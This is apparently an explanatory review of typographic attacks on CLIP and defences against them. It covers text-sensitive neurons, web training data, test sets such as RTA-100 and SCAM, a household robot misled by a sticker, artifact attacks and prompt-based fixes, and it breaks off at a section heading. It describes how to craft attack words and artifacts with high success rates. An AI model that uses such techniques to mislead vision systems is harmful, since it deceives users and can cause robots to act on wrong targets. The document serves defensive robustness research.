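# Prompt-level and fine-tuning defences against typographic attacks on CLIP

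## How words in a picture mislead CLIP, and where a defence can act

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in January 2021, and developers have since used it in image classifiers, object detectors, image generators and robots. A user can turn it into a classifier by typing a list of class names. But words in a picture can mislead it. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note on it saying "iPod". A typographic attack places a misleading word, called the attack word, in a picture so that the model predicts the word instead of the object. An attacker can do this with pen and paper. Researchers have proposed several ways to make CLIP resist these attacks without training a new model from scratch, and they differ mainly in which part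 of the system they change.

### Two encoders and one similarity score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models). The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, and it is 1 when the embeddings point the same way.

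OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures collected from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 of these pairs and computes the similarity between every picture and every text. The contrastive loss function rewards high similarity for true pairs and low similarity for all others. For each picture, it treats choosing the right text as a classification problem over the whole batch. It does the same for each text over the pictures, then averages the two results. Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption, but they switched because matching whole captions to pictures was much more efficient. The model can use any feature of a picture to make the match.

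Classification reuses the same matching ability. The user writes a class prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt embedding lies closest to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification, because the model sees no labelled examples of the task. The best version reached 76.2% in this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of class i as

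p(i) = exp(cos(w_i, x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_j, x)/τ)

Here x is the embedding of the picture, w_i is the embedding of the prompt for class i, and the sum runs over all the candidate classes. The temperature τ, which the model learns in training, sets how strongly a small lead in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity makes one class e³, or about twenty, times as probable as its rival. A small shift in x can therefore change the answer when two classes are close.

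A typographic attack produces that shift. Azuma and Matsui give the example of a dog wearing a yellow tag that reads "mouse". The tag doesn't change the embeddings of the prompts for "dog" and "mouse", because the text encoder doesn't process the picture. It changes only the image embedding x, which moves towards the embedding of "a photo of a mouse".

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

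*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) made CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks widely known. According to its credits, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read. The team examined individual neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, where a neuron is a single unit whose output is high for some pictures and low for others. To study a neuron, they generated synthetic images that maximised its output, looked up the real images that activated it most, and rendered English words as pictures to see which ones it responded to.

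Many of the neurons respond to the same subject across very different kinds of picture. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the written word "spider". A comparable person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older vision network, showed no significant response to text. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself.

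For a few neurons, the team sampled images at every level of activation, from strong inhibition to strong excitation, because picking only the most striking images would have made the neurons look more selective than they are. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. For a neuron the team had associated with Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images at the highest activations concerned him. This procedure measures how selective a neuron is when it fires strongly, but it can miss relevant images that barely activate it.

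If the same unit responds to an object and to its written name, writing the name should have some of the effect of showing the object. To test this, the team put wrong handwritten labels on common household items, which often changed CLIP's classification. They then automated the attack by printing a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The word "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the images as "waste container" while altering about 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

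These rates do not describe an average word, because Goh and colleagues searched for words that worked well by inspecting text-sensitive neurons and trying out short class names. The rates also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's image features, rather than from class prompts. This matters for defences because the attack succeeded without a text encoder, which means that the written word had altered the image features before any comparison with a prompt. An attack word also need not name the target class. The dollar-sign attack exploits what OpenAI describes as a "finance" neuron, which responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs.

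### Why web captions would teach a model to read

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggested that CLIP confuses words with objects because the two often appear together, as on product labels and shop signs. If a web page shows a tin of peas and the caption mentions peas, the model can match them by recognising either the peas or the printed letters, and contrastive training rewards both equally. Over millions of such pairs, the image encoder is likely to learn to place the written word near the object. Materzyńska and colleagues found signs of this when they used the image encoder alone to match photographs with pictures of the written class names. It chose the right name for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs and 15.58% of photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes. Both figures are far below normal zero-shot accuracy but above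 chance, which is well under 1%.

A year later, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) provided better evidence on the data itself in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran a text-recognition model over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture with identical spelling, or about 30% when they allowed for recognition errors. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to score how well images matched their captions. Painting over the text lowered the mean similarity from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture.

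The LAION figures probably overstate how common this pattern was in the separate collection on which OpenAI trained CLIP. LAION's makers used OpenAI's model to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and a model that favours pictures with matching text will tend to keep them. Lin and colleagues also found the pattern in Conceptual 12M, which had not been filtered with CLIP. Text appeared in 37% of its images and exactly repeated only about 6% of caption words.

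The training-data explanation is convincing because Lin and colleagues also trained new models on different selections of LAION. Models trained only on images containing text were the best at matching written words and the worst at ordinary recognition. With 12 million pairs and a ViT-B image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 12.9% after training on images with text only, 31.4% after training on a random selection, and 37.0% after training on images without text. They also trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs after removing every image with detectable text. Its similarity score between pictures of words and the same words as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, 52.6% against 63.3%, but it was trained on roughly a quarter as many pairs, so the effect of removing text cannot be separated from the effect of using less data.

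Cleaning the data means training again from the beginning, and users often want the model to read. Lin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures. Compared with training on images without text, training only on images with text raised BLIP's accuracy on questions that require reading from 13.7% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on general visual questions from 71.2% to 68.9%. A brand name or a street sign is part of what a picture shows, so any defence that suppresses all written words will eventually remove text the user wants read.

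### A household robot that picks up the label

A wrong class name can do more harm when a robot acts on it than when it only appears on a screen. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied this case in *Not What You Asked For*, using a simulated household robot that has to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. The robot's standard software recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which Iranmanesh and Liu regard as immune to written words, so they added a frozen CLIP model to represent other robots that rely on CLIP-like encoders. For each detected object, CLIP compared a cropped image with the name of the target. If the best similarity exceeded 0.28, the software marked that object as the target on a three-dimensional map of the home.

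The attack was a printed sticker with the target's name, placed on a flat surface along the robot's expected route and closer to its starting point than the real object. Only 59 of the 1,199 episodes were usable, because in the rest the robot failed at an earlier stage even without a sticker. In 40 of the 59 (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker itself. In three cases it picked up a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker. Once the wrong label was on the map, the robot acted on it without checking again, sometimes after wandering off for several seconds.

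The result shows how a brief misreading can persist through a longer task, but I would not read 67.8% as an estimate for robots in real homes.

The researchers added the CLIP component themselves and placed the stickers where they were easy to see. The unmodified robot completed the whole task in only 10 of the 1,199 episodes. Unlike in zero-shot classification, the software doesn't compare classes and only checks whether one similarity score passes a fixed threshold. Correct targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, which left little room to adjust the threshold. A defence that ranks the right class above the wrong one would probably not help this robot unless it also lowered the sticker's own score.

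### Three places to intervene

A defence has to change the prompt embeddings w_i, the image embedding x, or both, since these are the embeddings in the zero-shot formula. That choice determines what needs training and what happens to image embeddings that have already been stored, such as those the owner of a large picture archive may well have.

The class prompt is the easiest place for a defence to act. A user can reword it by hand, which involves no training. Azuma and Matsui instead learn a single word vector, the Defense-Prefix, and insert it before the class name in every prompt. Both encoders stay frozen (their weights do not change), so stored image embeddings remain valid and the user only has to compute one new text embedding per class. However, the attack word still affects x, and a new prompt can at most reduce how much that effect influences the classification.

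Changing the image encoder's weights goes closer to the source of the trouble. PAINT, which Azuma and Matsui use as a comparison, fine-tunes the encoder on pictures with misleading words and then averages the new weights with the original ones. The class prompts can stay as they are. But every picture now gets a different embedding, so the archive's owner must run all the pictures through the new encoder, at a cost that grows with the archive. (Other researchers leave the weights untrained and switch off the attention heads that carry written text inside the encoder, which likewise changes x.)

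Materzyńska and colleagues leave both encoders frozen and train a linear layer, a matrix that multiplies each embedding they output. Their "forget to spell" version reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to 256 while suppressing written words. Training it requires only precomputed embeddings. Azuma and Matsui correctly count this among the methods that force users to update stored image features, but the update is far lighter than for PAINT. It takes one matrix multiplication per stored embedding, without fetching the pictures or running the encoder again. The prompt embeddings must pass through the same matrix to remain comparable with the image embeddings. Because the layer acts only on the finished embedding, it can remove written words only as far as a linear map can separate them from the rest of the embedding.

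## Test sets and what their scores measure

Researchers test defences on pictures in which a word contradicts the object. They either add words to existing photographs with software or stick labels on real objects and photograph them. A model can score quite differently on the two kinds of picture, and its score also depends on the class names it is given.

### Words printed by software

A synthetic attack set can be as large as the photo collection it is made from. Azuma and Matsui built ten such sets, from ImageNet and nine smaller collections that cover pets, cars, food, satellite images and other subjects. They followed the procedure in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PAINT.

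The software shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops the central 224 by 224 square, the standard preparation for CLIP. It picks a wrong class name at random from the same collection and prints it in one of three fonts, at 20 to 40 points, in one of eight colours. A thin outline in a different colour keeps the letters visible on any background. The position is also random, but whole words must fit inside the picture.

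The average accuracy of undefended ViT-B/32 across the ten collections fell from 61.55% on the original pictures to 34.59% on the attacked ones. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, it fell from 42.98% to 4.86%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. A model can do worse than guessing because the attack word always names a wrong class on the list, so a model that picks the class it names is always wrong.

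Azuma and Matsui also used this procedure to make the training images for Defense-Prefix and their version of PAINT. High scores on the synthetic sets may therefore partly reflect training on the same fonts and colours. Photographs of real labels are a better test of whether a defence works on writing unlike its training images.

### Photographs of labelled objects

Four sets of such photographs are in common use. Materzyńska and colleagues made one, Disentangling, and described it as 180 images of 20 objects with 8 attack words. For the same set, Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Both counts give nine images per object, so one object is probably missing from the second count. The small number of attack words is a weakness, because a defence that performs badly on one of them could lose a large part of its score.

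Ilharco and colleagues made the PAINT set by placing notes on objects and taking 110 photographs. Some of the notes name something similar to the object, such as "ruler" on a pair of calipers.

RTA-100, from Azuma and Matsui, has 1,000 photographs in 100 categories, and each attack word is the name of another object in the set. They chose the lettering style, tag colour and pen colour at random, then photographed each object from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. They took all the photographs with one model of phone.

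*SCAM* (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models), by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), provides the largest and most varied set. Nine people with nine different phones took 1,162 photographs in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The words include road terms such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Of the 660 object labels, 437 occur only once, so a model can't do well by handling only a few objects.

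Each SCAM photograph also exists in two edited versions. NoSCAM covers the writing with the colour of the note, and SynthSCAM prints the same word back onto the note in a standard typeface (Roboto) and the original ink colour. The rest of the scene stays the same, so the difference between a model's NoSCAM and SCAM scores measures the effect of the writing alone.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks closely resemble real ones, but their counts only partly support this. They compared SCAM and SynthSCAM image by image for the models that scored above 90% on NoSCAM. For the average model, the handwritten and printed words had the same result on 989 of about 1,161 images. Of the remaining 172, the printed word alone fooled the model on 154 and the handwritten word alone on 18. Print is clearly the stronger attack, perhaps because it is easier to read. SynthSCAM also keeps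 the word on its note, so the result may not apply to words printed at random places in ImageNet photographs.

The table gives the size of each test set and the accuracy of OpenAI's undefended ViT-B/32 on that set under attack. The last column is the standard error, explained below.

| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words | All labels as candidates (Azuma and Matsui) | Two labels as candidates (Westerhoff and colleagues) | Standard error, in points |
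|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 171 | 19 | 8 | 43.27% | – | 3.8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 | 50.00% | 52.73% | 4.8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 47.20% | 51.40% | 1.6 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | – | 60.81% | 1.4 |

### How the list of candidate labels changes a score

Azuma and Matsui let the model choose among all the object and tag labels in a test set, which for RTA-100 means 100 labels. Westerhoff and colleagues offer only two labels for each picture, the object in it and the word written on the note, so random guessing scores 50%.

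The shorter list makes the test easier. Suppose a photograph shows a clock with a note that reads "taxi", and the image embedding has a similarity of 0.26 with the prompt for "clock", 0.25 with "taxi" and 0.27 with "compass". If the list contains only "clock" and "taxi", the model correctly answers "clock". If "compass" is also on the list, the model answers "compass", which is wrong. With the same model and the same prompts, adding names can never raise accuracy, because an object label that scores higher than every other name on the long list must also score higher than the attack word alone.

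Undefended ViT-B/32 scores 51.40% on RTA-100 with two labels and 47.20% with all of them, a gap of 42 images in 1,000. On the PAINT photographs the gap is three images in 110. Different prompts may also contribute to the gap, since Azuma and Matsui used only "a photo of a" followed by the class name, while Westerhoff and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 32 differently worded prompts. Still, the gaps are small, which suggests that nearly all of this model's errors on these sets come from scoring the attack word above the object, rather than from mistaking the object for something else.

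Testing against SCAM's full list of object labels could mark a model wrong when it hadn't made a real mistake, because the list includes near-duplicates such as "trash can", "trashcan" and "trash bin", or "apple" and "apples". Using only two labels avoids this but makes the NoSCAM test very easy. Most of the models score between 97% and 99.7% on it, and the ViT-B/32 that scores 96.47% there gets only 62.02% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

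Only some of the published scores are therefore comparable. Azuma and Matsui tested undefended CLIP and three defences with the same encoder, pictures, prompts and labels, so their scores can be compared with one another. So can the scores of the undefended models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. But the difference between a score in one paper and a score in the other would reflect both the defence and the label list. Even undefended CLIP has two published scores on Disentangling, 49.4% from Materzyńska and colleagues and 43.27% from Azuma and Matsui.

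The choice of encoder also makes defences hard to compare. The original PAINT experiment also used two labels per photograph, but its main result is for OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14. On those photographs, Westerhoff and colleagues measured scores of 40.00% for the undefended ViT-L/14 and 52.73% for ViT-B/32. A defence that starts from the larger model has more room to improve, so a bigger gain there doesn't mean it is the better defence.

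### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked pictures for which the model still names the object. The attack-word rate is the share for which it names the attack word. These add up to 100% when there are only two candidate labels, but they need not with a longer list. For example, a defence could change the model's answer from the attack word "taxi" to another wrong label, "compass", which would lower the attack-word rate without raising accuracy. OpenAI's researchers reported an attack-word rate of 95.4% for the word "trash".

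Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary pictures, limits what accuracy under attack can show, because a model that can't recognise an object without a label will seldom recognise it with a misleading one. For example, an undefended ViT-B/32 trained on a small sample of web data scores 74.68% on NoSCAM and 74.25% on SCAM. The handwriting in SCAM hardly affects its accuracy, but it gets a quarter of the NoSCAM pictures wrong even though they contain nothing to read and there are only two possible answers. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is far better at recognising objects but has a lower SCAM score, 60.81%.

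None of the attack sets measures reading ability, which is how well the model matches a written word in a picture to the same word as text. Materzyńska and colleagues tested this with both real words and nonsense strings. A model can resist an attack because it no longer reads the word, or because it reads the word and still labels the picture by the object. Both would raise accuracy under attack by the same amount, but only the second model could still be used to search a picture archive for a shop sign.

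### Sampling error, and why paired results would help

A test set is a sample of all the pictures that the researchers might have taken, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent pictures right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/110), or about 4.7 percentage points, on the 110 PAINT photographs and about 1.5 points on the 1,000 RTA-100 pictures. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 60% on the PAINT set is compatible with a true accuracy from 51% to 69%. Each photograph in that set accounts for 0.9 points of the score.

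These figures are probably too optimistic, because the pictures aren't fully independent. RTA-100 has about ten pictures per category and Disentangling has nine per object, and a model that fails on one picture of a frisbee is likely to fail on others. The formula also doesn't account for randomness in training. Defense-Prefix, for example, starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers might produce a slightly better or worse prefix.

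For the difference between two defences, the usual calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. At around 60% on RTA-100 the standard error of the difference is then about 2.2 points, and a lead of less than about 4 points could be chance. But researchers normally test both defences on the same pictures, and this makes a more precise comparison possible. Pictures that both defences get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only defence A gets right and c the number that only defence B gets right. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

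SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Per-image results are needed to judge whether a small gap between two defences is due to chance. Suppose defence A scores 61% and defence B scores 59% on the same 1,000 pictures. If they disagree on only 40 pictures and A is right on 30 of these, the standard error of the gap is 0.6 points, and A's 2-point lead is very unlikely to be chance. If they disagree on 400 and A is right on 210, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the same lead could easily be chance. The tables in Azuma and Matsui's paper give only percentages. This matters little for large gaps, but close comparisons, especially on the 110 PAINT photographs, can't be settled until someone publishes the per-image results.

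### Why undefended models differ so much

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-like models without any defence. The handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and the printed words in SynthSCAM lowered it by 36. Scores on SCAM range widely, from 32.04% for one of OpenAI's models to 91.82% for a ViT-B/16 trained on filtered web data. On RTA-100, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 36.90%, while a model of similar size, SigLIP ViT-L-16-256, scores 79.60%. SigLIP resembles CLIP, but it is trained to score each pairing of picture and text separately instead of picking the right text from the batch.

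Thirteen of the 99 models show almost no drop. They were trained on only 13 million or 128 million examples of web data, while the longest training runs used tens of billions, so they probably never learned to read text in images well. Without these models, the average drop would be about 30 points.

Training data explains part of the remaining spread. The clearest evidence comes from versions of ViT-B/16 that each saw one billion examples from differently filtered subsets of CommonPool, a public pool of captioned web images. The version trained on images whose captions overlapped with ImageNet class names scored 91.82% on SCAM. The version trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as similar scored 71.15%. Filtering data with a model that is vulnerable to typographic attacks seems to pass that vulnerability on to models trained on the data, and LAION's filter probably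 had the same effect.

The amount of training may also matter. A ViT-B/16 trained on one billion examples from DataComp, a filtered selection from the same pool, scored 80.10%, and one trained on 13 billion examples from a larger selection scored 68.39%. Westerhoff and colleagues list these models together as evidence about the choice of dataset, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of the length of training.

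A vision transformer such as ViT-B/32 cuts the picture into square patches, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches may help a model make out letters. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 60.81% on SCAM, and its ViT-B/16, trained on the same data, scores 39.71%. The survey includes six training sets with a model of each kind, and in five of them the model with smaller patches is more vulnerable, by 5 to 21 points. In the sixth, the smaller LAION collection of 400 million pairs, the model with larger patches is more vulnerable.

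Patch size may also explain why two studies disagree about model size. Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models are more susceptible to typographic attacks, whereas Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable link between size and accuracy on SCAM. Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's vision transformers, and among these the model that needs the least compute also has the largest patches. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is far larger than its ViT-B/16 but scores about the same on SCAM (40.14% against 39.71%).

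The evidence that SigLIP's training method protects it is weaker. When both methods used the same data, the two SigLIP models averaged 75.80% on SCAM and the two CLIP models 69.04%, but with only two models each, these averages are limited evidence. The smaller pair differ by 1 point and the larger pair by 12. The gap of nearly 43 points on RTA-100 between SigLIP ViT-L-16-256 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 also reflects different training data and slightly different patch sizes, and nobody has separated these effects.

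Given this spread, switching to a different encoder might help as much as adding a defence. Defense-Prefix, PAINT and the forget-to-spell projection were all developed on OpenAI's models, which are among the most vulnerable in the survey. The gains from these defences may well be smaller on an encoder that already scores 80% without a defence.

A more robust encoder doesn't always make the system built on it more robust. Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, replacing OpenAI's encoder, which scores 33.85% on SCAM, with one that scores 74.76%. The chatbot's SCAM score fell from 54.69% to 45.48%. Its NoSCAM score fell too, so the writing in the images lowered its score by about as much as before (44 points against 42). They tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, but the result suggests that an encoder's score is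 not a reliable guide to the score of a system built on it.

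## Class prompts rewritten by hand

Rewording the class prompts takes the least effort of any defence against typographic attacks, and users can do it in three main ways. They can describe each class in more detail, for example as "a dog, an animal with fur and a long snout". They can write many sentences for each class and average their embeddings. Or they can mention the writing in the image, as in "a photo of a dog with the word mouse on it".

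Only prompts that include the word written in the image have to change from one image to the next. Someone has to supply the attack word, or a text-recognition program has to read it before CLIP classifies the image. The program doesn't need to judge whether the word is misleading, because it can add any word it finds to every class prompt. Each new word then requires a new text embedding for every class, or 1,000 embeddings for an ImageNet classifier.

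### Averaging over many templates

A template is a sentence with a gap for the class name. *Less is More* (2023) tested whether CLIP is harder to mislead after training on data that leaves out images containing text, or on images with the text blurred. It used the 80 templates that accompanied the original CLIP paper, averaging the 80 embeddings for each class and rescaling the result to length 1. Westerhoff and colleagues did much the same with 32 templates, including "a bad photo of a", "graffiti of a" and "a jpeg corrupted photo of a", none of which mentions writing in the picture.

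If w_(i,t) is the embedding of class i in template t, scaled to length 1, and w̄_i is the mean over T templates, the score of class i is

cos(w̄_i, x) = (1/‖w̄_i‖) · (1/T) Σ_t cos(w_(i,t), x)

Apart from the scale factor in front, this is the average similarity between the picture and the T sentences. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of any single wording. It does little against an attack word, because a note that reads "mouse" probably raises the picture's similarity to both "a bad photo of a mouse" and "a drawing of a mouse".

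The average drop of 26 points on SCAM occurred even with these 32-template averages. The two published RTA-100 scores for the undefended ViT-B/32 also give a rough upper limit on the benefit of averaging. The higher score came from 32 templates and two labels per picture, and the lower from one template and all the labels. Using all the labels could only reduce the higher score, so averaging could have added at most 4.2 points, assuming both teams spelled the labels the same way. On the PAINT photographs, the limit is 2.7 points.

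### Telling CLIP which word is in the picture

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect when the prompts mentioned the attack word. Given a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it, CLIP chose "dog" when the prompts described only an image of a dog or an image of a cat. It chose correctly when the prompts also described the writing, as in an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it.

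To test this more widely, they printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class on each of 500 ImageNet pictures. In the basic condition, CLIP chose between two texts, "an image of" the true object and "an image of" the object named by the printed word. The other condition added two texts, which described each object with the printed word on it. For a cat labelled "dog", the added texts described a cat with the word "dog" on it and a dog with the word "dog" on it.

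Cheng and colleagues report improvements of 30% for CLIP-Base and 58% for CLIP-Large. If these are percentage points, CLIP-Large scored at most 42% with the basic texts, which is plausible because OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored about 40% on SCAM and on the PAINT photographs with two labels.

However, the test favoured the defence. The researchers knew the attack word exactly and inserted it into the prompts, and CLIP had only two objects to choose from. A working system would have to read the word itself and add it to the prompts for every class, including classes that resemble the true object. The words were also printed by software rather than handwritten. The gains are therefore best taken as what this kind of prompt can achieve when the attack word is read perfectly and there are very few classes.

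In the CLIP experiments, the more "informative" prompts described the writing. Cheng and colleagues did not test longer descriptions of the object, so the gains on CLIP are not evidence that describing a dog's fur or snout in more detail would help.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that CLIP "itself is not flawed" and that its image encoder extracts complete information. Part of their evidence came from Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a chosen score. For the picture of the cat, the heat map highlighted the animal's face when the text contained "cat" and the printed word when it contained "dog". They interpreted this as the text redirecting the image encoder's attention.

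A prompt can't change how CLIP's image encoder processes a picture, because the image and text encoders run separately and only their embeddings are compared. The heat maps differ because each one explains a different similarity score. They suggest that the image embedding kept information about the cat's face, which a suitable prompt could use. But the encoder still matters a great deal. Westerhoff and colleagues used the same templates for all 99 models, and scores on SCAM ranged from about 32% to 92%.

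Prompts can help more in a chatbot, because its language model processes the question and the image features together. Cheng and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, on 1,570 pictures from their TypoD dataset. The model had to recognise objects, identify colours, count things and answer common-sense questions. Printed words lowered its accuracy by 42 points with the ordinary question. The drop was 18 points when the prompt asked the model to describe the picture in detail before answering, and 14 when it also told the model to be unaffected by typographic text.

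The instruction reduced the drop only from 31.6 to 30.1 points when the chatbot had to answer immediately. Westerhoff and colleagues similarly found that telling several chatbots not to be fooled by typographic attacks left their vulnerability largely unchanged when they had to give a one-letter answer. Describing the picture first seems to matter more than the warning, and CLIP can't do that because it doesn't generate text.

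### Misspelt words and logos

An attacker can also push a model towards a chosen answer with graphics or with text other than a class name. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) call these artifacts in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They collected about 87,000 candidates from Conceptual 12M and removed any text that exactly matched a class name. They then pasted the candidates onto pictures of other classes, kept the ones that most often produced the target answer, and looked for the best position for each.

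The tasks were to identify a person's gender or age group, whether a person was smiling, an aircraft's model, and the country shown in a photograph. Some of the successful text was close to the class name, such as "senors" for "senior" or "J^P^N" for "Japan". Graphics also worked, including red-and-white designs for Japan and medical symbols for "senior". When each artifact was about a tenth of the size of the image, success rates reached about 90%, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%.

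Qraitem and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target answer with the artifact in place and the right answer when a plain mask covered the same area. This excludes pictures that the model got wrong only because the artifact hid the object.

Their defence extends the prompt that mentions the writing. A text-recognition program reads any words, another model detects logos and symbols, and the system adds a description of what they find to the prompt. One description was "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". The researchers asked LLaVA to describe the text and graphics itself, so it needed no separate detectors.

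These prompts lowered the success rate by up to 15% compared with standard prompts. An attack that worked 90% of the time would therefore still work at least 75% of the time, whether the 15% is relative or in percentage points. Text remained the most effective kind of artifact even with the longer prompts. The prompts helped least against graphics without text, perhaps because a literal description of a logo doesn't mention the association that misled the model.

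Like a lower attack-word rate, a lower success rate doesn't always mean higher accuracy when a task, such as naming a country, has more than two possible answers.

The benefit looks much smaller in the study by Qraitem and colleagues than in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but the two differ in too many ways to say why. Qraitem and colleagues used different tasks and a different measure of success, chose artifacts for their strength, and required their system to find and describe each one. Still, their test is closer to real use, where nobody gives the system the attack word.

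### What a change of prompt can and cannot do

An example with invented numbers shows how any change to the prompts works. Suppose embeddings have only four dimensions: dog look, mouse look, "dog" lettering and "mouse" lettering. Photo A shows a dog with a note that reads "mouse", and its embedding is 0.6 dog look plus 0.8 "mouse" lettering. All vectors have a length of about 1, so multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives the cosine similarity.

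Ordinary prompts put a weight of 0.75 on the appearance of the class and 0.66 on its written name. If a picture's embedding has a weight of 0.6 on the appearance of a dog and 0.8 on the written word "mouse", the dog prompt scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and the mouse prompt scores 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.53, so the attack succeeds. Better prompts might put 0.90 on appearance and 0.44 on the written name. The dog prompt would then score 0.54 and the mouse prompt 0.35, so CLIP would classify the picture correctly with the same image embedding.

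In Photo B the note is more prominent, and the embedding is 0.30 dog appearance plus 0.954 "mouse" lettering. The better prompts fail here because the mouse prompt scores 0.42 and the dog prompt scores 0.27.

The same example can include prompts that mention the writing. Adding 0.66 of "mouse" lettering to both ordinary prompts and rescaling them to length 1 helps the dog prompt more. The mouse prompt already contained "mouse" lettering, so adding more changes its direction less.

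| Prompts | Photo A: dog / mouse | Photo B: dog / mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.75 look, 0.66 lettering) | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.63 |
| More weight on look (0.90 look, 0.44 lettering) | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.42 |
| Ordinary, with the word "mouse" mentioned in both | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.83 |

Let a and b be the prompts' weights on look and lettering, and let p and q be the amounts of dog look and "mouse" lettering in the picture. If the prompts don't mention the writing, the dog prompt scores higher than the mouse prompt when a·p > b·q, that is, when a/b > q/p. The ratio q/p is 1.33 for Photo A and 3.18 for Photo B, while a/b is 1.14 for the ordinary prompts and 2.05 for the better ones.

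In this toy world, a prompt with no weight on lettering would classify even Photo B correctly, by 0.30 to 0. Real users can't set the weights directly. They can only choose sentences for the text encoder to turn into embeddings. CLIP also doesn't represent look and lettering in separate dimensions. A single neuron can respond both to spiders and to the written word "spider", so a prompt that matches the look of a mouse will probably match the word "mouse" to some extent.

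A prompt can only reweight the information that the image encoder has kept, because the image embedding is fixed before it is compared with the prompts. If a large note gave a picture of a dog the same embedding as a picture of a cat with the same note, no wording could tell the animals apart. The same limit applies to learned prompts such as Defense-Prefix.

Iranmanesh and Liu cite earlier work that traced typographic attacks to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. These heads pass information about writing in the image to the class token, an extra element that collects information from the image patches. The encoder computes the final embedding from this token before CLIP compares the image with any prompt.

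Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, reduced the influence of selected attention heads in the encoders of five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, which adds a single learned token to the prompt. Average accuracy on RTA-100 was 55.1% without a defence, 63.6% with Defense-Prefix and 71.7% with the altered heads. On Disentangling, however, Defense-Prefix did better for ViT-L/14, scoring 77.2% against 68.3%. The averages are consistent with a limit on how much prompts can help, but they don't show where it lies, because a single learned token isn't necessarily the best possible prompt.

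A system can also avoid the limit by changing the picture before the encoder processes it. *QuISE* (2026) does this for chatbots that answer questions about images. It finds text in the picture that influences the answer and replaces it with words unrelated to the question or the image. It makes two such edits and changes the original answer only if the chatbot's answers for the edited pictures agree.

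## Defense-Prefix: one learned token before the class name

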